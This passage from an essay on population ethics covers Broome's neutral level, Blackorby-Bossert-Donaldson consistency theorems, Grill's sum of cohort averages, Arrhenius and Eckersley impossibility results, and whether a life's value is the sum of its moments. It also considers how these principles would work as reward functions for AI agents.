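A defender of the deduction could measure the loss against the life the person would actually have had. Death would then earn a bonus of ½w in this example, and the ranking would be correct. But the misery would still count twice, and the value of a death would depend on which alternatives were available.

### A charge for each life

The repair that Broome accepts comes from population ethics. It uses a neutral level for adding a life, the lifetime welfare at which adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse. If n is the neutral level and Wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i, the value of the world is:

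V = Σᵢ (Wᵢ − n)

The sum covers everyone who ever lives. Bykvist (2007) explains that Broome sets n above the welfare of a life that is neutral for the person living it. As a result, some lives that are worth living for the people who have them make the world slightly worse.

In the table at the start, the world of long lives scores 2(4w − n) = 8w − 2n, and the world of short lives scores 4(2w − n) = 8w − 4n. The total welfare is the same, but n is subtracted four times in the world of short lives and twice in the world of long lives. On this account, a year added to an existing life is worth exactly the welfare it contains. Extending a life is better than replacing it because n is subtracted again for each new life.

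The formula values lives, but we can turn it into a sum over times by giving each charge a date. Two possible rewards for an agent are:

Charge at birth: Rₜ = (welfare of everyone alive at t) − n × (number of people whose lives begin at t)

Charge at death: Rₜ = (welfare of everyone alive at t) − n × (number of people whose last period is t)

For the two worlds in the table, they give:

| World and charge | Time 1 | Time 2 | Time 3 | Time 4 | Total |
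|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long lives, charge at birth | 2w − 2n | 2w | 2w | 2w | 8w − 2n |
| Short lives, charge at birth | 2w − 2n | 2w | 2w − 2n | 2w | 8w − 4n |
| Long lives, charge at death | 2w | 2w | 2w | 2w − 2n | 8w − 2n |
| Short lives, charge at death | 2w | 2w − 2n | 2w | 2w − 2n | 8w − 4n |

Broome regards this as a way to value longevity while keeping times separable. It requires more information than each column of the original grid contains, because a cell containing w doesn't show whether the person's life has just begun or is about to end. For a charge at birth, an agent can get this information by comparing who is alive at one step with who was alive at the step before. Comparing headcounts is not enough, because replacing one person with another leaves the count unchanged.

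Subtracting n for each new life doesn't rule out replacement. Suppose n is 3 and the old goat would have welfare 5 in each of her two remaining years. A kid with the same welfare over two years would add 10 − 3 = 7, less than the old goat's 10, so the agent would keep the old goat. But a kid with welfare 7 in each year would add 14 − 3 = 11, and the agent would let the old goat die. A designer who wants to rule out killing needs a separate constraint.

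### Birth or death?

Charging n at birth and charging it at death give the same total over a period that contains every life from beginning to end. The totals can differ if the agent's run stops while people are still alive. With a charge at death, the agent incurs no charge for creating people who will outlive the run. It may also keep someone alive in misery until the run is over to avoid the charge. A charge at birth removes both incentives, but the agent then incurs the whole of n for a person born near the end of the run, although most of that person's welfare falls outside it. If the agent discounts later rewards, the date also affects the size of the charge.

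Broome notes that a charge at death loosely resembles the common practice in economics of subtracting a fixed amount whenever someone dies. He prefers to place the charge at birth, or more exactly at creation, for a reason concerning early deaths. Many people think it is worse for a 20-year-old to die than for a newborn, which is puzzling because the newborn loses more years.

His answer is that a person comes into existence gradually. Suppose a full life has four periods and a human being becomes a person over the first two. We can then spread the charge over those two periods, with n/2 in each:

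| Life | Value by period | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full life | w − n/2, w − n/2, w, w | 4w − n |
| Death as a young adult | w − n/2, w − n/2 | 2w − n |
| Death in infancy | w − n/2 | w − n/2 |

Death as a young adult gives the lower total if w is less than n/2. If all of n were subtracted at death, the totals would be 2w − n for the young adult and w − n for the infant, so the infant's death would be worse whenever w is positive.

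If w is less than n/2, then 2w − n is negative, and the condition implies that the world would have been better if the young adult had never existed, even though both periods of that life were good. A full life still adds value as long as 4w is greater than n.

Spreading the charge also helps with a puzzle from Broome, who compares saving a baby who has just been born with creating a baby who will be born a moment later. The two cases differ only by a very short stretch of life, but many people think the difference is important. If the whole charge falls at the instant of birth, saving the baby is worth n more than creating one. If the charge builds up gradually, a baby whose life has barely begun has incurred almost none of it, so the two acts have nearly the same value. This removes the sudden jump but weakens the case for saving a newborn instead of replacing her, which is one of the judgements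 that made longevity seem valuable.

In *Early Death and Later Suffering*, the philosopher Jeff McMahan explains the intuition about early death differently. He holds that the misfortune of death depends on how much good life someone loses and on how strongly they are connected psychologically to the person who would have lived it. A fetus that dies at 28 weeks loses a great deal of good life but has almost no psychological connection to the adult it would have become, so on this account its death is a lesser misfortune. Broome, in *The Badness of Dying Early*, raises problems for this account and offers his own. McMahan suspects that the implications of Broome's version are just as implausible.

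One of Broome's objections to McMahan's account is that it leads to a circle. A life with welfare 1, −1, 4 in successive periods is better than 1, 1, 1, which is better than a single period at 1. But someone with little connection to the last period may have an interest in dying after the first, so the single period seems better than 1, −1, 4. McMahan replies that this last judgement is about a person's interest at a particular time, not about which life is better. The reply avoids the circle, but it also means that the account does not measure how much worse a death makes the outcome, which is necessary for an objective that scores outcomes.

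### Extending lives and creating them

Many people would rather extend a happy life than create a new one with the same total welfare. Masny (2025), in *Extension and replacement*, thinks it is hard to find a fully compelling justification for this preference in the literature. He proposes a new justification that also covers animals and humanity as a whole. Arrhenius (2008), in *Life Extension versus Replacement*, examines two earlier attempts to justify it, one of which uses Broome's neutral level.

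Arrhenius compares 5 billion people who live for 200 years with 5 billion who live for 100 years and are then replaced by another 5 billion who live for 100. Welfare per year is the same throughout. With a neutral level of n, the 200-year lives come out better by n for each of the 5 billion replacements. But the result would be the same if the first 5 billion lived for only 100 years and were twice as well off. A neutral level favours concentrating welfare in as few people as possible, and longer lives are only one way to do that. It also favours 1,000-year lives over twice as many 500-year lives. When lives are full of suffering, it favours a few long ones over a larger number of short ones with the same total suffering.

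Arrhenius thinks the intuition behind life extension is mainly that we shouldn't make people worse off when nobody benefits. To separate this from Broome's view, he imagines a couple who can either extend their child's life and have another child who will live only briefly, or leave their child's life short and have a different child who will live long. Both options produce one long life and one short life, so the neutral level gives no reason to choose between them. Arrhenius expects most people to favour extending the life of the child who already exists. The philosopher Krister Bykvist suspects that such examples draw on our beliefs about parents' duties to their children. If so, we may learn little from them about which outcome is better.

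Choosing the size of n is also difficult. Suppose a couple's only child would enjoy 80 very good years. If they have a second, that child will enjoy 80 such years but the first will live for only 41. Even if n equals the welfare of 40 very good years, having both children scores 121 − 80 = 41, while having only the first scores 80 − 40 = 40. To protect the first child, n would have to be above 41. But with a high n, a large enough population of good lives that fall below n can be worse than a population of terrible ones. With n at 40, ten people with lifetime welfare of −100 score −1,400, while 1,500 people with lifetime welfare of 39 score −1,500. Arrhenius regards this as a decisive reason to reject the view.

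The other attempt, which Arrhenius calls comparativism, subtracts value when people are worse off than they could have been. People who never exist have no such complaint, so replacing someone counts as a harm but failing to create someone does not. This fits the intuition about pointless harm better than a neutral level does, but it offers limited protection to existing people. Suppose ten people could each have welfare 10, for a total of 100, or each have welfare 1 alongside 200 new people who also have 1, for a total of 210. Subtracting 9 for the harm to each of the original ten leaves 120, so the outcome with the new people still ranks higher.

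Giving more weight to the harm only raises the number of new people needed to outweigh it. If avoiding harm to existing people takes absolute priority, sparing one of them a pinprick matters more than whether a vast future population has excellent lives or lives barely worth living. Comparativism would also be difficult to write as a reward, because the harm to each person depends on how well off they would have been under the options the agent rejected.

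## What do the theorems of population ethics say about judging each period alone?

Population ethics studies how to rank outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. The total principle adds up everyone's welfare, and the average principle divides that total by the number of people. A critical-level principle subtracts the neutral level for adding a life, which economists usually call the critical level, from each person's welfare and then adds up the results. If that level is zero, this is the total principle. An evaluator can apply any of these principles to people's lifetime welfare, or apply it in each period to the welfare of everyone alive then and add up the results.

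Suppose Rosa has a welfare of 10 in each of two periods and Karl has 4 in each. Karl could die painlessly after the first period, with no effect on Rosa.

| Principle | Both live for two periods | Karl dies after period 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Total, by period or by life | 28 | 24 |
| Average of each period, added up | 7 + 7 = 14 | 7 + 10 = 17 |
| Average of lifetimes | (20 + 8) / 2 = 14 | (20 + 4) / 2 = 12 |
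| Critical level of 5 for each period lived | 28 − 4 × 5 = 8 | 24 − 3 × 5 = 9 |
| Critical level of 10 for each life | 28 − 2 × 10 = 8 | 24 − 2 × 10 = 4 |

If Karl dies, the average in period 2 rises from 7 to 10, because only Rosa is left. The lifetime average falls from 14 to 12, because Karl is still counted and his life contains less welfare. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2001), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics*, note that killing someone shortens a life but doesn't change how many people ever live. For this reason, they apply their principles only to lifetime welfare. A critical level for each period has the same defect as a per-period average. It counts Karl's death as an improvement because his welfare in period 2 would have been below the critical level of 5, even though he would have enjoyed that period.

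The philosopher Thomas Hurka offered a different defence of averaging in 1983, which *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) quotes. He argued that a principle for valuing populations could never be the whole of morality, and that it needs separate constraints against killing existing people. Such a constraint would stop an agent from killing Karl, but it would not correct the ranking, so an agent that maximised the per-period average would still have a reason to leave him untreated if he fell ill.

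### Two consistency conditions

The table suggests that judging each period alone works badly with some principles and well with the total principle. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Temporal Consistency*, show that this is no coincidence. In their model, each person lives for an unbroken run of periods and has a welfare level in each. A level of zero marks a neutral period. They examine two conditions on the ranking of outcomes:

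- Period-by-period consistency: if two outcomes differ in one period only, their ranking doesn't depend on welfare in any other period.
- Forward-looking consistency: if two outcomes share the same past, their ranking doesn't depend on welfare in that past. It may depend on the present and the future together.

Forward-looking consistency, the weaker condition, lets a planner consider the whole future at once but requires the planner to ignore the past. Blackorby and colleagues prove that either condition, combined with standard axioms, leads to the repugnant conclusion.

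Their 2001 paper uses four basic axioms, which give a good idea of what "standard" means here:

- Strong Pareto: Pareto over people, applied to lifetime welfare, plus the rule that two outcomes with the same people are equally good if each person is equally well off in both.
- Continuity: small changes in welfare never cause sudden jumps in the ranking.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which person has which life.
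- Existence of critical levels: every population has a neutral level for adding a life.

Each of these axioms seems modest, and none refers to the repugnant conclusion. A short argument shows that they imply something stronger when combined with a consistency condition.

Suppose Ada has lived for one good period. She could die now, or live for one more period at a welfare of zero. The extra period wouldn't change her lifetime welfare, so by strong Pareto the two outcomes are equally good. They differ only in the present period, when Ada is alive at welfare zero in one and absent from the other. Consistency requires the ranking to stay the same if we change the past, so we can erase Ada's first period from both outcomes. The choice is now between creating a person who lives for one neutral period and creating nobody. These outcomes must also be equally good, so the neutral level for adding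 a life is zero.

This leads in a few steps to the repugnant conclusion. If one person has lifetime welfare of 100, adding 999 people with lifetime welfare of 0 gives an equally good outcome. Spreading the 100 units evenly, so that all 1,000 people have 0.1, is no worse unless the evaluator prefers inequality. Raising everyone to 0.2 is then an improvement by strong Pareto, so 1,000 people at 0.2 are better than one person at 100. The same steps work for any starting population and any positive welfare level, however low.

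The argument changes only Ada's past and never touches the future, so forward-looking consistency is enough to support it. The step that spreads welfare evenly makes the argument easier to follow, but the theorem doesn't need it. The principles that pass the consistency tests all have the form

V = Σᵢ φ(Wᵢ), with φ(0) = 0

where Wᵢ is the lifetime welfare of person i and φ is an increasing function. Any life with positive welfare then adds a positive amount, and enough such lives outweigh any fixed total. Letting the ranking discount future welfare does not help. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2002), in *Intertemporally Consistent Population Ethics*, find that the only principles that pass in that case are discounted versions of the same sum, and these also lead to the repugnant conclusion.

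Someone who judges each period alone could avoid the repugnant conclusion by subtracting 5 from the total for every period that a person lives. But then Ada's neutral period would count as a loss of 5, even though it makes no difference to her, and Karl's death would count as a gain. Strong Pareto rules out such subtractions, so the principles that satisfy the theorem's conditions do not recommend killing people whose lives are going well. Blackorby and colleagues do not think this justifies accepting the repugnant conclusion. They conclude that both consistency conditions should be dropped, and that any acceptable principle must take some account of history.

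Total utilitarians can accept the theorem without changing their minds, since complete utilitarianism meets all its conditions and they already accept the repugnant conclusion. Another response is to adopt the charge at birth. The entry for each period then records who is new, so an extra period at zero for Ada can be told apart from a new person at zero, and the step in the proof that erases her past fails.

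### Forgetting the dead

A rule that required evaluators to remember all of history would be hard to use. Blackorby and colleagues propose a compromise, in which an evaluator can ignore people whose lives are already over but not the past of people who may still be alive. Their earlier result in *Intertemporal Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert 1995) uses a condition of this kind, called independence of the utilities of the dead. It applies to people who are dead by a certain period in both of two outcomes, if each had the same birth date, length of life and lifetime welfare in both. The ranking of the two outcomes must not depend on how well off these people were.

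Together with other axioms, this leads to the critical-level family:

V = Σᵢ ( φ(Wᵢ) − φ(n) )

If φ is a straight line, V ranks outcomes as Broome's formula does, with n again the neutral level. If φ is concave, V also gives priority to people with worse lives.

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Intertemporal Social Evaluation*, explain that the condition about the dead has strong consequences when combined with the other axioms, because it then extends to everyone whom a choice leaves unaffected. Suppose a policy makes no difference to a group of people who will live in the distant future. By strong Pareto, lifetime welfare matters and birth dates don't, so we can instead compare two outcomes in which these people lived long ago and had lives just as good as they would have had in the future. They are now dead, so the condition lets us ignore how well off they were.

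Average utilitarianism fails this test even when it uses lifetime welfare. Blackorby and colleagues adapt an example from Derek Parfit in which a single parent has a disabled child. If the parent spends extra resources on this child, the parent's lifetime welfare is 6 and the child's is 5. If the parent instead has a second child and spends the resources there, the parent has 6, the first child 0 and the second child 6. The only other person who ever lives is Euclid, who is long dead. If Euclid's lifetime welfare was 4, average welfare is 5 when the parent helps the first child and 4 when the parent has a second. If it was −10, the averages are 1/3 and 1/2, so having the second child is better. The parent would therefore need to know how well Euclid's life went before deciding.

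In another of their examples, colonists settle on a distant planet and lose all contact with Earth. If the ranking depends on how many people live on Earth or how well off they are, the colonists cannot evaluate their own decisions without information they can never get. Hammond's earlier *Consequentialist Demographic Norms* (1988) derives classical utilitarianism from conditions that include a similar idea, the ethical irrelevance of distant ancestors.

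The 1995 result allows a positive neutral level, while the consistency theorems require it to be zero. These results don't contradict each other, because their conditions let an evaluator erase different parts of the past. The argument about Ada requires erasing the past of someone who is dead in one outcome and alive in the other. Independence of the utilities of the dead does not permit this, since it covers only people who are dead in both. An evaluator who follows this condition still knows that Ada has already lived, and can treat an extra period for her differently from a new life.

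For an agent that acts over many years, this considerably reduces the records it has to keep. Once someone has died, nothing the agent does can change their lifetime welfare, so it can delete their record. If φ is a straight line, the agent needs to know which of the people alive now existed before, but not how well their lives have gone. If φ is curved, it also needs to know each living person's welfare so far.

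Critical-level principles with a positive n can rank an outcome in which everyone has a life worth living below one in which everyone has a life not worth living. Arrhenius calls this the sadistic conclusion, and the earlier example of 1,500 fairly good lives and ten terrible ones illustrates it. Blackorby and colleagues prove that any principle that satisfies the four basic axioms, ignores the welfare of unaffected people and never has a negative neutral level must imply at least one of the sadistic and repugnant conclusions. They accept the sadistic conclusion and recommend a positive neutral level.

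### Averaging within birth cohorts

A recent proposal tries to keep what is attractive about averages without judging people by their momentary welfare. Grill (2023), in *The Sum of Averages*, finds it plausible that the number of future people doesn't matter much, as long as humanity continues and people's lives go well. He therefore groups people by year of birth, averages the lifetime welfare of each group and adds up the averages. If m people are born in year t, then

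aₜ = (1/m) × (sum of the lifetime welfare of people born in t)

V = Σₜ aₜ

Under this order, the value of a year depends on how the lives that began in it will end, and that of a life on who else was born that year, so the order is neither per-timestep nor per-person.

Grill assigns each life to its year of birth because the alternatives can reward early deaths. Suppose each life counted towards the average in every year it lasted. One person lives to 80 with a lifetime welfare of 90. Another could also live to 80, with a lifetime welfare of 50, or die at 70 with 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each of 80 years, for a total of 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, for a total of 5,730. The total rises by 130 even though the death harms the person who dies and benefits nobody. Assigning lives to their year of death can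 also reward early deaths. An early death can't change a person's year of birth, so under Grill's rule it affects the total only through that person's lifetime welfare.

Since each cohort has its own average, the welfare of the ancient Egyptians doesn't affect whether it is good to have a child today. A year without births would add no value, which seems wrong if many happy people are alive then, so Grill smooths the averages over about 30 years.

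Tarsney, Geruso and Spears (2023), in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies*, reply that Grill's view solves only the most literal version of the problem. It still implies that the value of having a child in ancient Mesoamerica depended on how well off people were in Egypt, although neither society could have known of the other. If animals count, it might be better to delay having a happy child until after a year in which billions of cicadas hatch, because the child would then do more to raise the average. Special relativity also creates a difficulty, because observers moving at different speeds can disagree about the order of events far enough apart in space, and so could disagree about who belongs to which cohort.

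Another objection, which Tarsney and colleagues consider decisive, is that a change can make everyone worse off and still raise every cohort's average. The table gives an example of the kind they describe.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Born in period 1 | Ana 10, Ben 6 (average 8) | Ana 9 (average 9) |
| Born in period 2 | Cleo 2 (average 2) | Ben 5, Cleo 1 (average 3) |
| Sum of averages | 10 | 12 |

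Each person loses one unit in outcome B, but Ben's later birth moves his life from a cohort where it is below average to one where it is above average. One could object that a person born at a different time would not be Ben. Tarsney and colleagues answer that favouring B is hardly more attractive in that case, because it would mean favouring the birth of a worse-off child while making everyone else worse off.

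The view also has its own repugnant conclusion, which Hurka pointed out in 1982. On a scale where 1 is barely above neutral and 1,000 is an extremely good life, 5 million years at an average of 1,000 are worth no more than 5 billion years at an average of 1. Grill thinks this may be acceptable, since many people value a long future for humanity more than a large population. For those who disagree, he suggests giving extra weight to high averages.

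Grill concludes that averaging suits only future lives with positive welfare, and that the lives of people who exist now and future lives not worth living need some other treatment. This restriction weakens some of the objections, but averaging could still apply to Ana, Ben and Cleo, since they could all be future people with good lives.

Economists already use sums of this kind. Tarsney and colleagues note that climate and macroeconomic models often add up an average for each period, mainly out of convenience and tradition, and that it is not always clear whether the average refers to the lifetime welfare of a generation or the momentary welfare of everyone alive. The difference matters because average momentary welfare rises when people like Karl die. Likewise, an AI heating controller rewarded for the average comfort of whoever is in the building gets a higher reward if the coldest tenant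 moves out.

### What every complete ranking gives up

So far, each principle has escaped one objection by running into another. Arrhenius proved that this is unavoidable for any ranking that is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of populations, and consistent, meaning that it never goes round in a circle. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, summarises one of his theorems. Every such ranking has at least one of six implications:

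- The repugnant conclusion.
- The sadistic conclusion, here in the form that adding a few people in torment can be better than adding many people with positive welfare.
- Anti-egalitarianism: an equal population can be worse than one of the same size with more inequality and lower total and average welfare.
- Anti-dominance: a population can be better than another of the same size in which everyone is happier.
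- Anti-addition: adding a group of people can be bad when adding a larger and worse-off group would be better.
- Extreme priority: no number of excellent new lives can make up for one person's fall from slightly positive to slightly negative welfare.

The total principle has the first implication. Averaging and positive critical levels lead to the sadistic conclusion, and the example of Ana, Ben and Cleo is a case of anti-dominance.

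Eckersley also presents a simpler theorem, which shows that four conditions cannot all hold. The quality condition requires that some equal population with very high welfare be at least as good as any population whose members all have very low positive welfare. Suppose ten people at 100 are such a population, and 2 and 3 count as very low. The inequality aversion condition implies that if ten people at 101 live alongside a large enough number N of people at 1, it would be at least as good for everyone to have 2. The dominance addition condition implies that raising the original ten from 100 to 101 and adding these N people, whose welfare is positive, does not make things worse. So N + 10 people at 2 are at least as good as ten people at 100. By the egalitarian dominance condition, N + 10 people at 3 are better still, so they are better than ten people at 100, which contradicts the quality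 condition.

Changing the unit from lives to periods doesn't avoid this result. If everyone lives only in the same single period, each life is one cell of the grid. Per-timestep and per-person orders then rank exactly the same populations, and any complete ranking of either kind violates at least one of the four conditions.

### Leaving some outcomes unranked

Eckersley concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective function in the strict mathematical sense, because such a function ranks every pair of outcomes. He has in mind systems that allocate medical care or assess risk in criminal justice, as well as more general agents. The theorems also apply to measures governments already use, such as the quality-adjusted life year, which weights each year of life by its quality.

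Eckersley argues that the theorems matter even for today's systems, because small decisions involve the same conflicts and chains of them can have large effects. A system that learns its objective from human feedback must also violate one of the conditions if the result is a complete ranking. Compromise formulas violate one too. For example, a weighted sum of total and average welfare may look balanced for today's population, but the total dominates the average if the population becomes much larger.

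Another option is to accept one of the unwelcome implications. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build any of them into a system while people disagree so much about which to accept. The case for accepting one is stronger than this objection suggests. *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics* takes the theorems to show that at least one of our considered moral beliefs is false. If so, a ranking is not defective because it violates that belief. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, blame the field's lack of useful advice for policymakers on its long effort to avoid the repugnant conclusion. Anyone who gives up that effort can keep a complete ranking, such as the total principle.

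Eckersley prefers to make the objective explicitly uncertain. One way is to let the system treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, so that neither is better and they are not equally good. He proves that at least two of the conditions must be uncertain. In the example above, three of the conditions together imply that N + 10 people at 3 are better than ten people at 100. A system that fully accepts those three has already ranked the two populations, so it cannot also call them incomparable.

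The other way is to assign probabilities to complete rankings, so that a system might be 70% confident that one outcome is better than another. Every complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the conditions' probabilities of being wrong must add up to at least 1, and at least one condition must have a 25% or greater chance of being wrong.

An agent still has to act when it cannot rank its options. Eckersley lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and treating the options as equally good, and considers none of them ideal. Treating incomparable options as equally good can leave an agent with a worse result. Suppose it regards any neutral level between 0 and 8 as reasonable, and prefers one plan to another only if that plan is better at every level in the range. Its first plan creates one person with lifetime welfare of 10.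 A plan that creates two people, at 10 and 5, is incomparable with the first, so the agent may switch to it. The two-person plan is also incomparable with creating one person at 9, so the agent may switch again. This last plan is worse than the first at every neutral level in the range. To prevent this, the agent would have to remember the plans it has given up and refuse any new plan that is worse than one of them.

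## Is the value of one life the sum of its moments?

Most of the examples so far calculate a person's lifetime welfare by adding up their welfare at each moment, which many philosophers think is a mistake. It is easiest to examine whether they are right by considering a single person, because questions about how to divide welfare between people then don't arise.

### The default view

Broome (2012), in *The Badness of Death and the Goodness of Life*, calls his account of the value of a life a "default theory", one that is reasonable to hold as long as there are no good arguments against it. Cullity (2005) sets out the account in *Weighing Lives*, a review of Broome's book of the same name. Broome assigns zero to the level of momentary welfare at which going on living would be neither better nor worse for you. The value of your life is then the sum of your momentary welfare at all the times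 you live. This zero applies to a moment, whereas the neutral level for adding a life, n, is an amount for a whole life.

Suppose a person rates each year from 0 to 10, and living through a year rated 2 is neither better nor worse than dying before it. Each year's value is then its rating minus 2. Three years rated 6, 5 and 1 contribute 4, 3 and −1, so the life is worth 6. Without the last year, it would have been worth 7. Adding the raw ratings instead gives 12 with the last year and 11 without it, which wrongly counts living through that year as good for the person.

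The sum makes sense only if four things are true:

- A person has a level of welfare at each time, and these levels settle how good the whole life is.
- Welfare has a cardinal scale, and we can compare it between times.
- The scale has a fixed zero between years that are worth living and years that are not.
- Each time adds an amount that doesn't depend on the other times or on the length of the life. An average fails this condition, because a good year lowers it if the other years were even better.

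Epicurus gives a reason to doubt the third condition. He argued that death is nothing to us, since there is no time at which it harms us. If he is right, living longer might never be better or worse for anyone. Every level of welfare would then be neutral, an idea that Broome's chapter *A Life Worth Living* (2004) rejects. Broome compares death to cutting the last chapter of a book. The book loses six thousand words, although none of the remaining pages loses any. Similarly, an early death can make a life worse as a whole without making it worse at any time.

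An argument for the fourth condition comes from choices under uncertainty. Broome (1992) takes a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives a sum across people, and extends it to the times within a life. The extension relies on a "principle of temporal good", which makes the good of a life depend only on how good things are at each time in it. A coin toss shows how this leads to a sum. Suppose a life has two periods, and write V(a, b) for the value of a life with welfare a and then b. The first gamble gives either 9, 9 or 1, 1, and the second gives either 9, 1 or 1, 9. In each period, both gambles offer an even chance of 9 or 1, so by the principle they are equally good. If the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes, then

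V(9, 9) + V(1, 1) = V(9, 1) + V(1, 9)

and therefore V(9, 9) − V(9, 1) = V(1, 9) − V(1, 1). Raising the second period from 1 to 9 adds the same amount whatever the first period was like. The same reasoning works for any other numbers, so V must be a sum with one term for each period. But someone who cares about having an even life would prefer the first gamble and reject the principle. The argument also allows some periods to count for more than others.

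### The shape of a life

In *Well-Being and Time*, Velleman imagines two lives with the same total of momentary welfare. One improves gradually from a deprived childhood to a peaceful retirement. The other begins blissfully and ends in misery. Velleman expects most people to think that the first life is better. Dorsey (2015), in *The Significance of a Life's Shape*, calls the general idea the "shape of a life hypothesis", which is roughly that a life is better when its momentary welfare rises over time.

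Broome lists several formulas that could replace the plain sum. The table applies some of them to three lives, each with four periods and a total welfare of 16.

| Formula | Rising: 1, 3, 5, 7 | Falling: 7, 5, 3, 1 | Even: 4, 4, 4, 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Sum with weights of 0.7, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 | 18 | 14 | 16 |
| Sum, plus half of each rise and minus half of each fall | 19 | 13 | 16 |
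| Sum minus the variance, a measure of unevenness | 11 | 11 | 16 |
| Welfare in the best period | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Welfare in the last period | 7 | 1 | 4 |

The second and third formulas both favour the rising life, but they treat a longer life differently. In the third, the rises and falls in the middle cancel out, so the bonus for improvement depends only on the difference between the first and last periods. If the person with the rising life lives for one more period at 2, the sum goes up by 2 but the bonus goes down by 2.5, so adding a period worth living makes the life worse overall.

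Velleman thinks the value of a life depends on its story, which no formula of this kind can capture. He imagines offering a politician ten years of success, either in his thirties or in his fifties. Velleman suspects the politician would have no preference if he knew only the dates. He would care once he learned that the later success would come at the end of a slow rise and the earlier one would come before a collapse. Similarly, winning an election after years of effort and winning the lottery might improve someone's momentary welfare equally, but only the election win makes the effort worthwhile.

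Another of Velleman's examples compares two lives that are equally good at every moment, so every formula in the table gives them the same score. In one, ten troubled years of marriage end in divorce, followed by a happy second marriage. In the other, the couple go through ten equally troubled years and then become happy together. Velleman thinks the second life may be better because the bad years were the foundation of later happiness.

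This example challenges the sum more than the rising and falling lives do, because giving moments unequal weights could explain those. But it is hard to imagine the two marriages without also imagining regret over the first one in the later years. In a chapter that shares the title of Velleman's essay, *Well-Being and Time*, the philosopher Richard Kraut holds that the story of a life matters only when it affects our experience. He judges a whole life by adding the good and subtracting the bad. On his view, regret makes the life with the divorce worse, but the story alone does not.

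Velleman also objects that if welfare simply added up, a happy childhood would permanently raise the lowest value a life could end up with. He doubts that anyone reads the first chapters of a biography and thinks its subject is already fifteen years ahead. A defender of the sum can accept this consequence. If a child's happiness is valuable for its own sake, it is not strange that later misfortunes leave that value in place.

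### Can hardship make a life better?

Cullity gives the real example of Nelson Mandela, who had low momentary welfare while he was a prisoner on Robben Island. Cullity thinks Mandela's life as a whole was better for him because he triumphed over adversity, and that it would have been less good without those periods of low welfare. This goes further than the example of the marriages, because it suggests that improving some moments of a life and worsening none could make the life worse.

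The example is hard to interpret because Mandela's imprisonment was part of the struggle that led to his later achievements. A fairer test would compare his actual life with one that had the same achievements but more comfortable years before them. His actual life may be more admirable, but it is less clear that it was better for him.

Broome suggests another way to defend the sum. If you work hard on a project that eventually succeeds, the success may make the earlier years better for you than if the project had failed. Broome describes this as a sort of backwards causation of goodness. Suppose three years of work have welfare 3 each if the project succeeds and 1 each if it fails, and the next year has welfare 5 either way. The four years are then worth 14 if the project succeeds and 8 if it fails, which is the sum of their welfare in each case. In *Value Holism*, Chappell (2011) defends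 the related view that the welfare value of a moment depends on what happens at other moments.

Cullity replies that in Mandela's case this would mean that going to prison made him better off at the time, which is hard to accept. Velleman makes a similar point about people who grow up in adversity. We might say that a good adulthood compensated for a bad childhood, but not that the childhood wasn't so bad after all.

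Cullity also has a deeper worry, that we seem to judge the life as a whole first and then divide its value among the years. If so, lifetime welfare determines momentary welfare, not the other way round. Broome made the same complaint about spreading the value of longevity over the moments of a life, since dividing up a total doesn't help us find it. His reply works better for projects, where we can say that the extra value belongs to the years of work because the effort in those years was not wasted. It is harder to find such a reason for counting years of suffering as good.

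### No momentary welfare at all

In *The Passing of Temporal Well-Being*, Bramble argues that momentary welfare does not exist and that only whole lives go well or badly for people. His main argument is that anything that counts as welfare must matter for its own sake, and only lifetime welfare does. For example, parents of a newborn want her whole life to go well, and they don't count a happy childhood both as part of that life and as a separate benefit.

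Bramble also imagines someone who could make their final period more comfortable by taking a drug they have spent most of their life opposing. If taking the drug would make the life worse as a whole, Bramble thinks the person has most reason to refuse it, however great the comfort. If moments mattered independently, a large enough gain in comfort should outweigh the loss.

A further argument concerns double counting. An 80-year life contains about 2.5 billion seconds. If the welfare of every second and every longer period counted in addition to the welfare of the whole life, people would have implausibly high welfare. Bradley (2021), in *A Defense of Temporal Well-Being*, replies that we should count only the basic goods and bads, such as episodes of pleasure and pain. The value of a year comes from those that occur in that year, and the value of a life comes from all of them, so neither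 total is an extra good. Similarly, if two people each have 10 units of happiness, the total is 20, and we don't add that to the two 10s to get 40.

Bramble's second main argument is that nobody has a credible theory of momentary welfare. An instant has no duration, but a pleasure takes time, so nobody can feel pleasure at an instant. If we use short periods instead, we have to decide where they begin and how to count pleasures that span two of them. He proposes that a hedonist, who thinks only pleasure and pain matter, should count these directly towards lifetime welfare.

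Bradley thinks this brings the two sides close together. If a pain reduces lifetime welfare and happens at a particular time, we can define how well that time goes by what its events contribute to the life. We can still ask whether it is better for good contributions to come early or late, even though Bramble calls the comparison between rising and falling lives ill-conceived. This approach works well for pleasures and pains, but less well for another theory Bramble mentions, which values a life by where a fully informed version of the person would rank it among all their possible lives, because such a ranking need not divide into contributions with dates.

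### A very long life barely worth living

Adding up moments has an unwelcome consequence when lives differ greatly in length. Suppose an excellent life lasts 80 years with welfare of 100 a year, a total of 8,000. A life with welfare of 0.01 a year is barely worth living, but if it lasts a million years, its total is 10,000. If the value of a life is the sum of its moments, the longer life is therefore better for the person who lives it.

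Temkin (2009), in *Aggregation within lives*, calls this the "Single Life Repugnant Conclusion" and credits the philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart with considering it first. McTaggart described a creature like an oyster, with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain, whose life could have more value than any human life if it lasted long enough. In Roger Crisp's version, a soul waiting to be born can choose between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and an oyster's life of mild pleasure, which can last as long as the soul likes. Parfit compared a century of ecstasy with an eternity in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes.

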